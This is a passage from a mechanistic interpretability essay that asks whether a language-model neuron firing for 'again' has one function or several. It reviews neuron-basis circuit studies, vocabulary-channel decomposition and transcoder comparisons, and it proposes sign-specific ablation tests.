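All of this assumes that a neuron is a sensible thing to describe. Perhaps the "again" neuron combines several functions, or is only a fragment of one. The number of functions depends partly on bookkeeping, because we can rewrite any activation as

A × w_out = max(A, 0) × w_out + max(−A, 0) × (−w_out)

The right side describes exactly the same computation using two units that can only add, one for "again" and one for "minus again". Many tools for interpreting models, including transcoders with ReLU features, use such units, so they would need at least two features to represent this neuron. Whether the neuron has one job or two is interesting only if its positive and negative activations have different causes or uses.

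Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and compared its scores for "have" and "has". They then kept a candidate set of neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference between the two scores remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. This is close to the number of features needed from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors using a small number of active features. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's summed output instead of individual neurons, and the task required about a hundred times as many of those coordinates.

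Arora and colleagues score a neuron by the difference between its activations on two paired sentences, multiplied by the sensitivity of the result to that neuron. The score doesn't treat positive and negative activations separately, so with equal sensitivity, a rise from −3 to −1 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 3. But they count the same neuron at different positions as separate parts of a circuit, so the "again" neuron could support the word at "once" and suppress it at a full stop without contradiction. Because they use average activations, the method also leaves the constant part of each neuron's output in place, which makes it well suited to the problem of the stream's average.

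Avrahamy and colleagues divide neurons into smaller parts. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a weight vector w and reflects it into a nearby vector v:

v = w × (I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²)

The method adjusts h to maximize the kurtosis of v's token scores, with a penalty for moving v away from w. It then hides the tokens that contributed most and repeats the process. After 50 rounds, it has split w into a set of "vocabulary channels", each tied to a small group of tokens. This requires the model's weights but no text.

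They tested it on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. A language model was given a text that activated a neuron and had to pick the matching channel description from five. It was right 49–60% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and 36–49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoders. In another test, they had the models describe output vectors in words. Removing one channel cut that channel's tokens in the descriptions by 87–90%, while removing a different channel from the same neuron raised them by 14–24% on average, with wide variation. So a single weight vector often does contain several separable meanings. Different inputs activate different input channels, but whenever the neuron fires, it writes all its output channels at once.

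ROTATE gives a neuron one description for positive activations and another for negative ones. To produce them, Avrahamy and colleagues divide the channels of w_in by polarity and combine each group with all the channels of w_gate. Two descriptions aren't enough for the "again" neuron, because its activation is positive both when g and i are positive and when both are negative. Avrahamy and colleagues focused their input tests on gate vectors partly because the gating activation is mostly positive, but this neuron's support for "again" after "once" depends on a closed gate. A fuller version would also divide the gate's channels by polarity, giving four descriptions. It would also show whether w_in has one channel for "again" and another for words like "meanwhile".

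In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also counts each sign of a neuron separately and calls the signs "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations one includes. In his examples, the weak activations are on related material. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

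The positive pole of the "again" neuron reverses this pattern. Its strongest activations, such as the one on "door", have no apparent connection to "again", while the weaker ones after "once" are easy to understand. Someone who audited only the strong activations would probably class the pole as not yet understood. Including the weak ones would reveal two groups of contexts with opposite gate signs, so even a single pole seems too coarse a unit for describing this neuron.

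Cammarata also argues against superposition as an explanation of neurons that seem to have unrelated functions. He thinks these neurons usually start with one function and extend to related ones, as when a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". His argument concerns how a network assigns concepts to neurons, so it doesn't refute the proposed explanation for "door", which requires only that some token directions overlap in the stream. With 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, some must overlap regardless of how the network assigns concepts to neurons.

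Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Both results are consistent with a neuron that adds "again" in one context and subtracts it in another, because each firing involves only one concept. Unlike their "John" neuron, the "again" neuron fires with both signs when its gate is open.

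A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that it adds one fixed vector in an amount that depends on context. This fits the "again" neuron well, as long as the amount can be negative. On this view, the neuron has a single output, and the apparent contradiction comes from expecting that output to have the same sign in every context.

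Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's jobs differently, by grouping its firings according to which parts of the model caused them and which parts use the result. Most of the neurons they studied had a single group, or one far more important than the rest. Their method seems the best test for the "again" neuron. If the same earlier components drive its readings at "once" and before "Meanwhile", we should think of it as having one job with a changing sign; otherwise, it has at least two jobs that share an output vector.

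Weak activations may matter more in OLMo-7B than in the single model on which Tigges and colleagues tested them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in prediction loss in 23 models, including 17 that, like OLMo-7B, use all their neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5% of its neurons per token, compared with 37.9% for the smallest, but this was still about twenty times as many neurons. So even if each neuron is readable, a prediction may depend on too many of them to follow.

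The neuron is the right unit for the claim that a neuron writes against what it reads, because the re-pairing test showed that training matches each output vector to its own neuron's input. For claims about meaning, the better unit seems to be a neuron in one combination of signs, or one of its vocabulary channels.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to run the ablation of the "again" neuron proposed earlier on one sign combination at a time. The activation is zero when g or i is zero, so removing one combination wouldn't create a sudden jump at its boundary. If the support after "once" is real and useful, removing the activation when both readings are negative should lower the probability of "again" in places where it is the next word. If the response to "door" has no function, removing the activation when both readings are positive should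 leave the prediction loss about the same.

Researchers should also replace each activation with the average for its combination. If predictions then get worse where the gate is open and the input value is negative, particularly before words such as "meanwhile", the suppression there is more than a constant offset.

Other measurements would test the remaining explanations:

| Measurement | If the neuron opposes the word | If another explanation is right |
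|---|---|---|
| Subtract the stream's average before taking the signs of g and i | The neuron still mostly lowers the score when "again" is more present than usual | The suppression is no longer tied to the presence of "again" |
| Compare i with the score of "again" just before the last MLP | A more negative i goes with a higher score | The two are nearly unrelated, so the label for w_in is wrong |
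| Add up what all neurons in the layer write along the "again" direction | The layer's total has the same sign as the neuron's contribution | The total is near zero or has the opposite sign |
| Repeat the analysis on depletion neurons chosen at random from every layer | Many also reverse their effect on something recognizable | The "again" neuron is an exception |

In the first measurement, researchers should subtract the average only when calculating the signs, because giving the model the altered stream would change its computation.

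Later components can compensate for the removal of a depletion neuron in an earlier layer. To test for this, researchers could reduce the neuron's output a quarter at a time, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did with attention heads. If the direct change in the residual stream grows steadily while the scores hardly move, later components are compensating.

Transcoders offer a test that doesn't depend on individual neurons. Oh and colleagues point out that each transcoder feature also has one vector for reading and one for writing, and that nobody knows whether these vectors are opposed in the way the neurons' vectors are. If features trained to reproduce a layer's output were also mostly opposed, the opposition would be part of what the layer computes. If they reproduced the output equally well without it, the opposition would come from how the layer divides that computation among its neurons.
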